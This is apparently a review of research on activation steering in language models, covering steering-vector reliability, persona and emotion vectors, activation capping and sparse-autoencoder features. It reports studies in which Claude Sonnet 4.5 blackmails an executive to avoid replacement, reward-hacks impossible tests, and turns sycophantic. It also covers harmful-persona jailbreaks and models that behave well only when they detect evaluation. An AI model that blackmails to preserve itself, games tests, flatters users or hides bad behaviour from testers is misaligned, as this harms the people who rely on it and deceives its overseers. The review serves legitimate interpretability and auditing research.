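| System prompt discourages the behaviour | User message encourages it |

(One pair of sentences looks reversed. For the belief that AI is not an existential threat, the supposedly encouraging sentence tells the model that AI very likely is one.)

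A transferred vector may do badly because it transfers badly, or because nothing steers well under the new prompt. *Relative steerability* separates the two:

relative steerability = (slope of the transferred vector on the new prompts) / (slope of a vector built from the new prompts)

If a vector made for the test setting has a slope of 2 and one transferred from another setting has a slope of 1.5, the ratio is 0.75. The researchers scaled the vectors to the same length before comparing them, so that a longer vector would not look better just because of its length. When they analysed the ratio, they also dropped cases where the slope in the denominator was below 0.25, because dividing by a number close to zero yields mostly noise.

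Datasets that steered well under the standard prompt usually also steered well under the changed prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. On average, though, steering was weaker under the changed prompts, particularly in Qwen.

Vectors transferred better between prompts under which the unsteered model already behaved alike. Relative steerability fell as the gap in unsteered behaviour grew, but the correlations were weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen). The correlations were stronger for the vectors' directions, which were less similar when the model's unsteered behaviour differed more between the two prompts (−0.63 and −0.86). Tan and colleagues rightly consider this dependence on existing behaviour a problem, since people mostly want to steer a model towards something it doesn't already do.

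### Agreement between the contrast pairs

Tan and colleagues showed that steering is unreliable on some datasets but did not settle why. Joschka Braun studied that question in a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, finished in June 2025 and posted in February 2026. The thesis tests only Llama-2-7b-Chat, on 36 of the datasets, and builds each vector from 250 pairs of prompts. Braun counts an input as anti-steerable if steering at strength 1 lowers m, which differs slightly from using the sign of the slope over seven strengths. About a third of all inputs were anti-steerable by this test, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

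Braun suggested that unreliable steering might be predictable from the contrast data, by checking how well the activation differences agree before averaging them. Braun's measure, *directional agreement*, is the average cosine between the differences and the steering vector, which is their mean. For example, the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1) average to (2, 0), which has a cosine of 0.89 with each. The differences (1, 2) and (1, −2) are just as long, but their larger components cancel, so their average, (1, 0), has a cosine of only 0.45 with each. Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs, and both correlations were statistically significant.

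The second predictor is how well the vector separates positive from negative examples. Braun projects all the activations onto the line through the two group averages and computes

d′ = |mean of positives − mean of negatives| / √(½(variance of positives + variance of negatives))

If the group averages are 1 and −1 and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If the standard deviation is 2, d′ is 1, and a cut at the midpoint between two bell-shaped groups would put 31% of the examples on the wrong side. A higher d′ was also associated with larger effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs.

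The link between agreement and effect size is partly arithmetic. If all the differences have the same length L, their average cosine with the steering vector v is exactly ‖v‖ / L, so higher agreement means a longer vector. In Braun's data, the typical difference was about twice as long as the vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable, which corresponds to cosines of about 0.5 and below 0.25. Braun, like Tan and colleagues, multiplies the raw average by the steering strength, so steering at strength 1 shifts activations further for datasets with high agreement. The link between agreement and anti-steerable inputs is better evidence, since a longer vector should make an effect larger without changing its sign.

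Braun also measured separation along directions learned by two standard classifiers, and concluded that separation predicts reliability whichever projection one uses. The results don't support so general a conclusion. For one of the classifiers, linear discriminant analysis, d′ had no significant correlation with d′ along the steering vector, and it hardly differed between the more and the less steerable datasets. Both classifiers separated even the less steerable datasets almost perfectly, but this was almost inevitable with 1,000 activations of 4,096 entries each, because a flat boundary can split so few points in so many dimensions almost any way. Braun also measured the separation on the same activations used to train the classifiers, so it isn't evidence that a better steering direction existed.

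### Seven ways to write the training prompts

Perhaps better prompts would produce more reliable vectors. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a short paper that shares its experiments with the thesis, combined three ingredients:

- the answer, already filled in at the end of the question;
- an instruction to show the behaviour or to avoid it;
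- five worked examples, answered with or against the behaviour.

A prompt can use any one of the ingredients, any two, or all three, which gives seven prompt types. The usual method uses only the first. Without a filled-in answer, the positive and negative prompts differ only in their instructions or examples, and the researchers record the activation at the last token of the prompt.

Vectors from all seven prompt types raised the average preference for the behaviour, and none was clearly best. Steering lowered this preference on 29% to 43% of test inputs, depending on the prompt type. On the six least steerable datasets, it did so for about half the inputs, and the average effect was negative for some prompt types. Vectors from the same dataset differed surprisingly across prompt types, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Even so, datasets on which steering worked well with one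 prompt type tended to be those on which it worked well with the others.

Individual inputs were much less consistent. Across inputs, the effects of vectors built from five worked examples were even negatively correlated with those of many other vector types. Whether a question is anti-steerable therefore depends on both the question and the vector, so a list of anti-steerable inputs for one vector may be useless for another.

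The comparison also undermines directional agreement as a general predictor. Prompts with instructions produced far higher agreement than the usual recipe. With an instruction and no filled-in answer, vectors made from only ten pairs had cosines above 0.95 with one another for most datasets. Yet they steered no better. A likely reason is that every pair in a dataset contained the same two instructions, so the difference between the two texts appeared in every activation difference and raised the agreement, whether or not it had much to do with the behaviour. High agreement shows that the pairs have something in common, and that something may be the wording. (All the tests used the plain question format, which may have favoured vectors from the usual recipe.)

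### Whether one direction is too simple

Braun concludes in the thesis that the method itself causes the problem. Adding a vector makes the same change to every activation, and some behaviours may need a change that depends on the starting activation. Braun argues that better training data cannot solve this, because all seven prompt types worked poorly on the same datasets. In the short paper, Braun and colleagues are more cautious and leave open the possibility that the training data fail to bring out a direction that does exist.

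The careful version fits the evidence better, because all seven prompt types used the same underlying questions and the comparison changed only how they were presented. If the questions about a behaviour are ambiguous, or cover several behaviours under one name, adding an instruction before them will not fix the problem. Tan and colleagues list small or poor datasets among the possible explanations for why some behaviours could not be steered.

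The multiple-choice format could also produce low agreement by itself. Suppose the behaviour contributes exactly the same vector b to every pair, which is the ideal case for steering, and the letters add u when the intended answer is A and −u when it is B. Balanced letters cancel in the average, which is b, but not in the single differences, b + u and b − u. If u is perpendicular to b, the cosine between each difference and the average is

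‖b‖ / √(‖b‖² + ‖u‖²)

which drops to 0.25 once u is about 3.9 times as long as b. A behaviour with a perfect direction of its own would then look like one of Braun's worst cases, merely because the letter left a stronger trace than the behaviour did. Braun regards the letter effect as one instance of a more general disagreement between directions. It may be, but the experiments do not show how much disagreement would remain without it.

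To decide between these explanations, someone would have to write new questions for the worst datasets and score free-text replies instead of multiple-choice letters. If steering still failed, the case against a single direction would be much stronger. For now, it is a reasonable guess that a single direction is not enough for some behaviours, but the evidence does not show that better data cannot help.

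### Tests on newer models

Later studies have used newer models than Llama 2, but they have also changed the measurements. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, towards 50 behaviours at layer 15. GPT-4.1 scored the open-ended replies from 0 to 100. The correlation between steering success and the distance between positive and negative examples was −0.045, which is indistinguishable from zero.

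This result doesn't necessarily contradict Braun, because the two studies measured different things. Bas and Novak describe their separation measure loosely, in one place as a difference in activations and in another as a difference in how strongly the examples express the trait. Neither description matches directional agreement or d′, which both account for how much the examples scatter. Bas and Novak also measured success by the final score of the steered replies, so a behaviour that the model shows anyway can score well even if steering adds nothing.

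The kind of behaviour mattered more in their results. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8, while a plain instruction to the same model scored 87.9. For imitating public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and the instruction scored 89.1. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can strengthen a disposition but cannot supply facts about a person's life. This explanation is plausible for Marie Curie but less so for pirates and vegans, where steering also scored clearly lower than the instruction. Steering also reduced coherence, which averaged 49.3 over all trials, compared with about 88 with prompting.

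*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses a different predictor, based on the *logit lens*. The logit lens takes an activation from the middle of a model and feeds it into the final step that turns activations into token scores, skipping the remaining layers. Billa measured how often this gave the correct answer the highest score, and compared that accuracy with how much a difference-in-means vector could raise the probability of a target answer. Over 24 sets of short completion tasks in five models, the rank correlation between the best accuracy at any layer and the largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91. Continents did well on both measures, while odd and even numbers did well on neither.

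The accuracy in one model also predicted steering in others. Accuracy in Gemma 2 2B correlated at 0.88 with the steering effects in Llama 3.1 8B, which fits the finding by Tan and colleagues that the same behaviours are easy to steer in different models.

But Billa's test favours its predictor, the logit lens. Success meant raising the probability of a single next token, and the logit lens measures how directly an activation already points to such a token. Refusing a request or flattering a user takes many tokens, and no single token represents the behaviour. The correlation also depended on carefully matched tasks, and across five more varied sets it was 0.18 and not significant.

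Billa explains the failures much as Braun does. In some layers, a small neural network could recover the answer from the activation when the logit lens could not, and Billa takes this to mean that the model represents the concept nonlinearly. But the logit lens uses only one linear readout, as Billa acknowledges, and another might have worked. The small network may also have learned some answers itself, since it got every geography question right while the model got only 60% right.

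Billa recommends amplifying a sparse autoencoder's feature at such layers, as a nonlinear method that might work where a difference in means fails. But amplifying a feature also steers with a single vector, the feature's decoder direction. That direction may work better than the difference in means, but it is still subject to any limit that applies to every fixed direction.

### Steering only some inputs

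If a vector helps on some inputs and has the opposite effect on others, it can be applied selectively. In the table of invented values, leaving input B unsteered would raise the average slope from 0.5 to 0.75. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) describes a way to do this with a second vector, which represents a condition such as a harmful request. The program compares the model's activation with the condition vector at one layer and steers only if the result falls on the chosen side of a threshold. One code example checks the condition at layer 9 and adds the behaviour vector at layers 10 to 15, so it steers at several layers. Users can also combine conditions and behaviours in rules such as "if C1 then B1".

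*ALTSTEER* (2026) lists several related methods. AdaSteer adjusts the steering strength to each input, using one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. SafeSwitch uses a classifier on the model's internal states to decide when to intervene. AlphaSteer learns a change that depends on the input, under a mathematical constraint meant to leave responses to harmless requests unaffected. ALTSTEER adds a second kind of steering that moves the model from a refusal towards a constructive alternative.

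All of these methods deal with refusal, and they decide whether to apply the vector based on what the request is about. This protects harmless requests from the vector. It doesn't solve the problem of anti-steerable inputs, where the behaviour is wanted but the vector pushes the model away from it. If the refusal vector made the model less likely to refuse a particular harmful request, these methods would still apply it.

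To catch such inputs, the condition would have to predict the sign of the vector's effect. When a multiple-choice test supplies the intended answer, one can measure the sign by running the model with and without the vector, but an open-ended request has no marked answer to compare against. Different vectors also fail on different inputs, so a predictor trained for one vector would probably need retraining for the next. This would add computation, and a single vector was attractive because it needed little.

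## Character and emotion vectors in large models

The experiments on forty behaviours used models with 7 or 14 billion parameters and mostly scored a choice between two letters. Since 2025, researchers have built vectors for broader targets, such as a personality trait, an emotion or a model's usual character. They have tested these vectors in open models of up to 70 billion parameters and in Anthropic's commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and have scored whole replies and tasks. Earlier research had found that refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction, which gave some reason to expect these broader vectors to work.

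### Persona vectors

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced *persona vectors*, steering vectors for character traits. Contrastive Activation Addition needs hundreds of questions about each behaviour, while a persona vector needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the rest of the process is automatic. The vector is again a difference in means.

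Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in *The Assistant Axis* and describe how they automated it. With the help of Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. The same model wrote five system prompts for each role and 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, which gave 1,200 replies per role. A second model judged whether each reply played the role, and the researchers dropped those that didn't. They then averaged the activations over all tokens of the remaining replies.

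This removes the answer letter that could contaminate a CAA vector. But the vector can then reflect any other difference between the two groups of replies, such as length or vocabulary, and any consistent mistake by the judge.

Subtracting a persona vector suppresses the trait, which is useful when fine-tuning has accidentally introduced an unwanted one. But the weights keep the unwanted change, so someone has to subtract the vector during every reply and accept the damage to the model's abilities. That damage can be large, as Raj's ten-point loss in school mathematics shows. The alternative is to add the vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning, which reduces the pressure on the weights to change in that direction. The vector is then removed, so the finished model runs without steering. Because the model was trained with the vector, its abilities need testing without it.

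### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's paper on emotions, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, covers 171 emotion words. For each word, Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, about a character who feels the emotion. The instructions forbade the word itself and its direct synonyms. The researchers averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token onwards, when the emotion should have become apparent, and computed

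v = (average activation on stories about this emotion) − (average over all the emotions)

The vector for "calm" contrasts calm with the average emotion, whereas a CAA vector contrasts a behaviour with its opposite. The researchers also ran the model on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the directions in which its activations varied most, and removed these directions from every emotion vector, aiming to take out variation unrelated to emotion.

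A vector made from stories might still carry the stories' content. To check, Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model and asked it "What just happened?" The model did not recount events from the stories, though the tone of its answer sometimes changed.

The researchers next tested whether the vectors affect the model's preferences. They had the model choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, and converted its choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess. They then steered on the words describing half of the activities and left the other half unsteered as a control. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303.

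However, the steering was very strong, with a vector half the length of a typical activation added at each of several middle layers. When the researchers applied "blissful" steering at that strength and asked the model to describe defrauding elderly people, it wrote about brightening someone's day and did not mention fraud. Some of the change in preference may therefore have occurred because the model processed the activity incorrectly.

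#### Blackmail

The blackmail test used much smaller steering strengths. A strength of 0.05 means the added vector is a twentieth as long as a typical activation. In the test, the model plays Alex, an AI system that reads a company's email. Alex learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues tested an earlier, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version was too aware of being evaluated to blackmail anyone in this scenario.

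| Vector | Blackmail at −0.05 | Without steering | Blackmail at +0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Desperate" | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| "Calm" | 66% | 22% | 0% |

Steering with each vector raised the blackmail rate in one direction and lowered it in the other. This is good evidence that the direction matters, since general damage to the model is unlikely to reverse its effect when the sign changes. The researchers also tried vectors for emotions that a speaker has reason to feel but does not show. These had little or no effect on blackmail, so steering along an arbitrary emotion-related direction isn't enough. Random vectors of the same length, which Raj used, control more directly for the size of the push.

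The rates come from one artificial scenario and a different snapshot of the model, so they are weak evidence of how often the released model would blackmail anyone. But they show that adding a small, fixed vector can change a decision the model reaches through a long chain of reasoning, which the multiple-choice tests could not show.

The "angry" vector had a less regular effect. Blackmail peaked at a strength of about 0.025 and then declined. At 0.1 the model exposed the affair to the whole company, which left it nothing to threaten with. Strong steering against "calm" often had the same result. Judged by the blackmail rate alone, strong steering with the "angry" vector would look safer than mild steering. Fitting a straight line to such a curve, as the steerability measure of Tan and colleagues does, would also hide the rise and fall.

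Whether the emotion is pleasant also makes little difference. Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector reduced blackmail. Subtracting "nervous" increased it, and the model then expressed few of its usual moral reservations in its reasoning.

#### Reward hacking and sycophancy

*Reward hacking* means passing a test with a trick that defeats the test's purpose. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass. Raising the strength of the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to 0.1 increased the share of runs with reward hacking from about 5% to about 70%. Raising the strength of the "calm" vector over the same range reduced the share from about 65% to about 10%.

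In one task, the model had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers faster than ordinary Python code can. Without steering, it cheated in 30% of runs. It always cheated when steered at a strength of 0.05 towards "desperate" or away from "calm", and never when steered in the opposite directions. In the sample transcript with the "desperate" vector, the reasoning shows no visible emotion, whereas steering away from "calm" produced capital letters and exclamations. A reviewer who reads only the text could therefore miss the influence of the "desperate" vector.

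Adding the "calm" vector also made the model more sycophantic, as did adding the "happy" or "loving" vector, while subtracting any of the three made its replies harsher. In one example, a user believed that their paintings predicted the future. The unsteered model politely disagreed, but with the "loving" vector added at a strength of 0.1, it encouraged the belief. Steering that prevents blackmail in a rare emergency could therefore make ordinary conversations worse.

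### The assistant axis and activation capping

Lu and colleagues looked for a direction that represents the model's usual character. They worked with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, open models from Google, Alibaba and Meta. When they compared the averages for all the roles, the main difference between them ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to reviewers and consultants, and the models' default character lay close to the second end. The researchers defined the *assistant axis* as

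v = (average activation in the default character) − (average over the fully played roles)

They first steered with this vector at a single middle layer. Adding it made the models more resistant to jailbreaks that ask a model to adopt a harmful character. Without steering, these jailbreaks produced harmful replies in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question without a jailbreak. With the vector added, the models usually still answered but moved to a harmless subject rather than refusing. Subtracting the vector made the models more likely to take on a character. For example, Qwen, told to act as a debugger, introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience.

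Models can also leave their default character without any jailbreak. In simulated conversations about coding or writing, the activations stayed near the Assistant end of the axis. They moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or questioned the model about its own nature. A constant steering vector would be applied as strongly in the coding conversations, where it is unnecessary, as in the others.

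*Activation capping* changes an activation only if it has moved too far. With v scaled to length one and a threshold τ, the rule is

h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

If the projection h·v is at or above τ, the minimum is zero and the activation doesn't change. If it is below τ, the rule adds just enough of v to raise it to τ, so the "cap" is actually a lower limit here. With τ = 2 and the toy vector (0.89, 0.45, 0) from the first section, the activation (1, 0, 2) has a projection of 0.89, so capping adds 1.11 units of v. The activation (3, 1, 1) has a projection of 3.13, so capping doesn't change it. The earlier formula for fixing a dot product would have set both projections to 2, lowering the second by 1.13.

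#### Fewer harmful replies, at what cost

The researchers tried several thresholds and ranges of layers on Qwen and Llama. The best threshold was the 25th percentile of the projections they had recorded while the models answered questions as many different characters. They note that this is about the average for the default Assistant. If so, many ordinary replies must also fall below the threshold, so "only outside the normal range" is not quite an accurate description of the rule. An average this low is also surprising, because most of the recorded replies came from prompts to play a role, and the axis was built so that the Assistant would score high.

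With the best settings, capping reduced harmful replies to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance. Lu and colleagues measured performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings raised a few scores slightly. The mathematics result is encouraging because constant steering did so badly on the same kind of test in Raj's experiments.

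A 60% reduction from a starting rate of 65% to 88% still leaves roughly a quarter to a third of the jailbreaks working. The researchers also chose the settings by their results on these jailbreaks and ability tests, which makes the winning combination look somewhat better than it would on new questions. They then checked it on separate conversations, including one in which the uncapped model had come to encourage a distressed user's suicidal thoughts, and capping reduced the harm there as well. Because the main comparison is between capped and unsteered models, it is unclear how much of the benefit depends on the threshold and how much a constant vector would also have achieved.

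The threshold also depends on the data used to set it. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that thresholds set on English text do not transfer to other languages in Qwen 3 32B. Capping changes replies that were fine if a language's ordinary activations lie below the English floor, and if they lie far above it, the model can drift a long way before capping takes effect.

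### Vectors from recursive feature machines

*Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) obtains a vector from a classifier called a *recursive feature machine* (RFM) rather than from a difference in means. The method starts with prompts labeled for whether the concept is present, as few as 64 per concept, and repeats two steps at each layer.

1. Train a classifier that predicts a label for any activation by comparing it with the labelled ones, where closer examples count for more.
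2. At each labelled activation, compute the gradient g, the direction in which the prediction changes fastest. Average the matrices ggᵀ over all the examples to get a new matrix M.

The classifier measures how similar two activations x and z are by

K(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) / L)

where L sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. In the first round, M treats all directions alike. In later rounds, differences along directions that affected the prediction count for more, and other differences count for less. At the end, the steering vector is the top eigenvector of M, the direction to which the classifier is most sensitive.

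For example, suppose the gradients at two activations are (2, 0) and (2, 1). The average of ggᵀ has the rows (4, 1) and (1, 0.5), and its top eigenvector is about (0.97, 0.26). This vector points mostly along the first entry, on which both gradients agree, and slightly along the second. Reversing its sign gives an equally valid eigenvector, so the labels also have to determine which direction means more of the concept.

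The classifier can draw a curved boundary, but the intervention still adds a fixed vector, so the classifier can only improve the choice of vector. Beaglehole and colleagues steered towards concepts such as Shakespearean English, programming languages and science subjects, and combined several of them by adding their vectors. They report that earlier contrastive methods could not steer towards some of these concepts.

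A direction that detects a concept well does not necessarily steer a model well, or vice versa. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) compared RFM vectors with directions that two fine-tuning methods, LoRA and ReFT, learned for steering. Across 11 tasks, the RFM vectors both detected concepts reliably and steered well, while the fine-tuned directions were mainly good for steering.

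#### Are larger models easier to steer?

In an expanded version of the work, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) tested hundreds of concepts and found that newer and larger models were easier to steer. This finding appears to contradict Ali and colleagues, who saw a refusal vector weaken in larger versions of Llama 2. *Science* published the expanded study in February 2026, according to MIT News.

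The two findings can both be true. Ali and colleagues tested only refusal, while Beaglehole and colleagues tested a wide range of styles and subjects. Beaglehole and colleagues also adjusted the steering strength for each model and concept, so the relative strength could differ between larger and smaller models. A larger model also writes better Shakespearean English to begin with, which could make its steered replies more convincing even if the vector works no better. The newer result is stronger evidence about concepts in general because it covers so many of them, but it does not show that unwanted behaviour becomes easier to suppress as models grow.

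The study also leaves the problem of variation between inputs unsolved. UC San Diego Today's *A new method to steer AI output uncovers vulnerabilities and potential improvements* lists adapting the steering to specific inputs among the next steps.

### One layer or several

All these studies build vectors from labelled or contrasting examples, but only some of them steer at a single layer.

| Experiment | Layers changed | Main comparisons |
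|---|---|---|
| Emotion vectors, preferences | Several middle layers | Activities without steering; other layers |
| Emotion vectors, blackmail and reward hacking | Probably one, about two-thirds of the way up | Opposite sign; for blackmail, also other emotion vectors |
| Assistant axis, constant vector | One middle layer | Opposite sign; questions without a jailbreak |
| Assistant axis, capping | 8 of 64 in Qwen, 16 of 80 in Llama | The same models without capping |
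| RFM vectors | Every layer | Earlier contrastive methods |

The second row is inferred from Sofroniew and colleagues' default. They use a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model unless they state otherwise, and they don't name a different layer for these two tests.

The number of layers matters because additions to the residual stream accumulate. Adding αv at each of n layers adds nαv in total if the layers in between neither amplify nor remove it. Eight additions at a strength of 0.05 then total 0.4, a much larger intervention than a single addition at 0.05. A paper that gives only the strength per layer can therefore understate the size of the intervention.

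Capping at several layers adds less in total than adding a constant at each one, because each cap adds only enough to raise the projection to the floor. Suppose the floor is 4 at three successive layers and the projection starts at 3. The first cap adds 1. If the next layer's own output then lowers the projection to 3.4, the second cap adds 0.6. If the layer after that raises it to 4.5, the third cap adds nothing. The total is 1.6, whereas adding a constant 1 at each layer would give 3.

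Lu and colleagues found that capping was useful only when applied to several layers at once. This is probably because the request for the harmful character is still in the prompt, so later layers can push the activations back towards it after a single correction. Adding the constant vector at one layer did reduce harmful replies, perhaps because it could shift the activations further than necessary, so that enough of the shift remained after the later layers.

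Reading a concept from activations seems to depend less on the layer than steering does. In the preference experiment, the emotion readings predicted the model's choices about equally well at all depths, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers. Beaglehole and colleagues combined readings from all layers of Llama 3.1 8B to detect hallucinations. This beat the best single layer by one to five percentage points on three tests, but the single layer did better on a fourth, which had only 50 test prompts.

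These experiments do not show whether small additions at several layers do less damage than one larger addition, because the vectors, the models and the rules for adding the vectors all changed along with the number of layers. Testing this would require adding the same vector at the same total strength, divided among different numbers of layers.

### Steering in laboratory audits

Developers also use steering to test a model before release. A model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic tried to suppress this recognition when it assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5. During training, the model had become more likely to notice that it was being evaluated, and sparse autoencoder features related to evaluation had become active more often. The auditors steered with these features and with contrast vectors made from pairs of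 statements, such as one calling a scenario fictional and another calling it real. This made the model say less often that it was being tested.

*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review on the forum LessWrong, puts the resulting change in misaligned behaviour at 0% to 8%. A rise could mean that the model had been hiding bad behaviour from its testers, or that steering disturbed the model enough to cause some. Steering with random vectors of the same length helps to distinguish between these explanations.

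The method is easier to check on a model whose behaviour outside tests is known. Hua (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to write type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, when it appeared to be under evaluation. Steering made it behave during evaluation as it would in ordinary use. The vector came from the model before this training, so an auditor may not need contrast data from the final model. However, type hints are harmless and easy to count, and steering may work less well on a model that hides more complicated behaviour.

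Auditors need to know what they are looking for to use contrast vectors, but features allow a more open-ended search. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes earlier work at OpenAI that compared a model before and after harmful fine-tuning and selected the features whose activations had changed most. This method can point to a cause that nobody had considered.

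Anthropic's system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, uses both emotion vectors and sparse autoencoder features to study misaligned behaviour. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) points out that the card does not report both for the episodes that matter most, which makes the emotion vectors harder to interpret. Stories about desperate characters also describe desperate situations, so the "desperate" vector could represent the emotion, the lack of a way out, or some mixture of the two. Feature activations from the same episodes might distinguish these possibilities, and would also show whether the features and emotion vectors indicate the same cause.

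## Changing a single feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

The idea of controlling a large model through one feature became widely known in May 2024, when Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic experimented on Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's mid-sized model at the time. They had trained dictionaries of features on the model, and they set some of those features to extreme values while it wrote. The experiment still shapes what people expect from feature interventions, though Claude 3 Sonnet is now several generations old.

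### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The researchers trained the autoencoder without choosing concepts for it to find, then interpreted individual features by reading the texts that activated each one most strongly. For one feature in the largest dictionary, nearly all the strongest activations came from mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Weaker ones came from similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions.

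The researchers checked this label by having Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, rate how well about 1,000 activating texts fitted it. Texts that activated the feature strongly fitted the label well, and those that activated it weakly fitted less well. The feature was also the most active one, on average, when Sonnet read the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several other languages. The researchers found it harder to determine how reliably a feature activates whenever its subject comes up, and they left that question to later work.

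Anthropic's researchers then clamped the feature to ten times its maximum observed activation, and the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic also let the public talk to a modified version, Golden Gate Claude. Lee (2024) writes in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* that it was available for about a day and mentioned the bridge in its answer to any question. Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that the model kept mentioning the bridge where it was irrelevant until Anthropic reversed the change. Lee describes the change as adding the feature's vector to the model's representation of every word, which is single-layer steering with a decoder direction.

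Other features had subtler effects. Templeton and colleagues found one that was active on many kinds of programming error, including misspelled variables and division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. When they clamped it to a large positive value, the model invented an error message for code that had no bug. At a large negative value, the model predicted what faulty code would have printed without the bug. With a slightly different prompt, it rewrote the code correctly, although the researchers note that this result depended on the prompt's details. Another feature was active on functions that add numbers, and clamping it on code that did something else made the model respond as if the code added numbers.

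These results are evidence that the labels capture something about how the model uses the features, because the researchers based each label on texts where the feature was active and then tested it on prompts where the feature was inactive. But they picked these features because they were easy to interpret, and they showed sample replies without counting how often steering worked or measuring its effect on the model's abilities. They also did not compare the bridge feature with a difference-in-means vector for the same subject. Turner and colleagues had already made GPT-2 XL talk about weddings with a vector from a single pair of prompts, so making a model keep returning to one topic does not by itself show that features steer better.

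### Twenty-nine features and social bias

In October 2024 Durmus and colleagues, also at Anthropic, measured the effects of changing features instead of relying on sample replies. *Evaluating Feature Steering* covers 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social biases. The researchers measured bias with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. Many of these questions do not give enough information to answer, so the correct choice is that one cannot tell. The bias score reflects how far the model's other choices follow stereotypes. The researchers measured ability with MMLU and with PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research.

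The model's ability held up fairly well at steering strengths between −5 and 5 on the study's scale. Beyond that range it declined, and at the extremes the model could become unusable. Within the range, features had some of the intended effects. Raising a feature that was active on discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score, but it also raised the age bias score, which its label did not suggest. The most useful feature, for neutrality and impartiality, lowered bias scores on nine social dimensions without much loss of ability.

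Even the intended effect would have been hard to predict from the label. Steering with a feature that is active when people discuss gender bias could make a model more careful about stereotypes or more inclined to produce them. The activating texts would be the same in either case because they show what the encoder detects, whereas the effect of steering depends on the decoder direction and how later layers process it. Durmus and colleagues concluded that the contexts in which a feature is active do not always predict its effects, and some later methods choose features by their effect on the output instead.

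The side effects may have a simple explanation in the design of BBQ. A feature that makes the model more likely to name a person when the text doesn't give the answer could raise bias scores for several social groups at once, while one that makes it more likely to answer "cannot tell" would lower them all. The neutrality feature may therefore have reduced prejudice or only made the model more cautious. BBQ also contains questions that the text does answer, and a model that had only become more cautious would get more of those wrong.

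A steering vector built from examples of gender bias might have changed the age score as much as the feature did, or more, so the age result does not show that features have more side effects than steering vectors.

### Why researchers wanted features

Supporters of features value them partly because nobody has to collect examples of a behaviour and a dictionary of features may contain concepts nobody was looking for. Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and security flaws in code. They warn against reading too much into this, since a feature for lying may exist simply because the model represents the concept of lying.

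A second advantage of features is that researchers can inspect them before using them. They can read the texts that activate a feature and look at its neighbours, the features with the most similar directions. The bridge feature was near features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, two other places in San Francisco, and further from features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite. A steering vector comes with only the data that produced it, so researchers have to run further tests to learn what else it contains.

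Features may also separate concepts that contrast data would mix together. If someone built a vector for programming errors from pairs of faulty and correct programs, and most of the faults were misspelled names, the vector would partly represent misspelling. The code error feature did not activate on misspellings in ordinary prose, so it seems to have avoided this confusion. Templeton and colleagues also found separate regions around a feature for inner conflict, including regions for balancing trade-offs, opposing principles, and emotional struggle and guilt. A vector averaged over a few hundred stories about conflicted characters would blend all of these.

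The last of these three arguments is the strongest because it concerns the quality of the direction. Using a feature saves less labelled data than it appears to, since finding a suitable one requires examples of the wanted behaviour or repeated trials.

### Missing, split and mislabelled features

The dictionaries were incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. For each concept, they checked only the five most active features on a short prompt, so they may have missed some. Still, they found that a dictionary usually had a feature for a concept only if the concept was common enough in the training text. They estimate that a dictionary would need about a billion working features to include one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. In the 34-million-feature dictionary,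 about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 12 million working features.

An autoencoder can represent a concept without having a single feature for it. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. Steering towards New York City then requires finding and combining the right features, which is less simple than changing just one.

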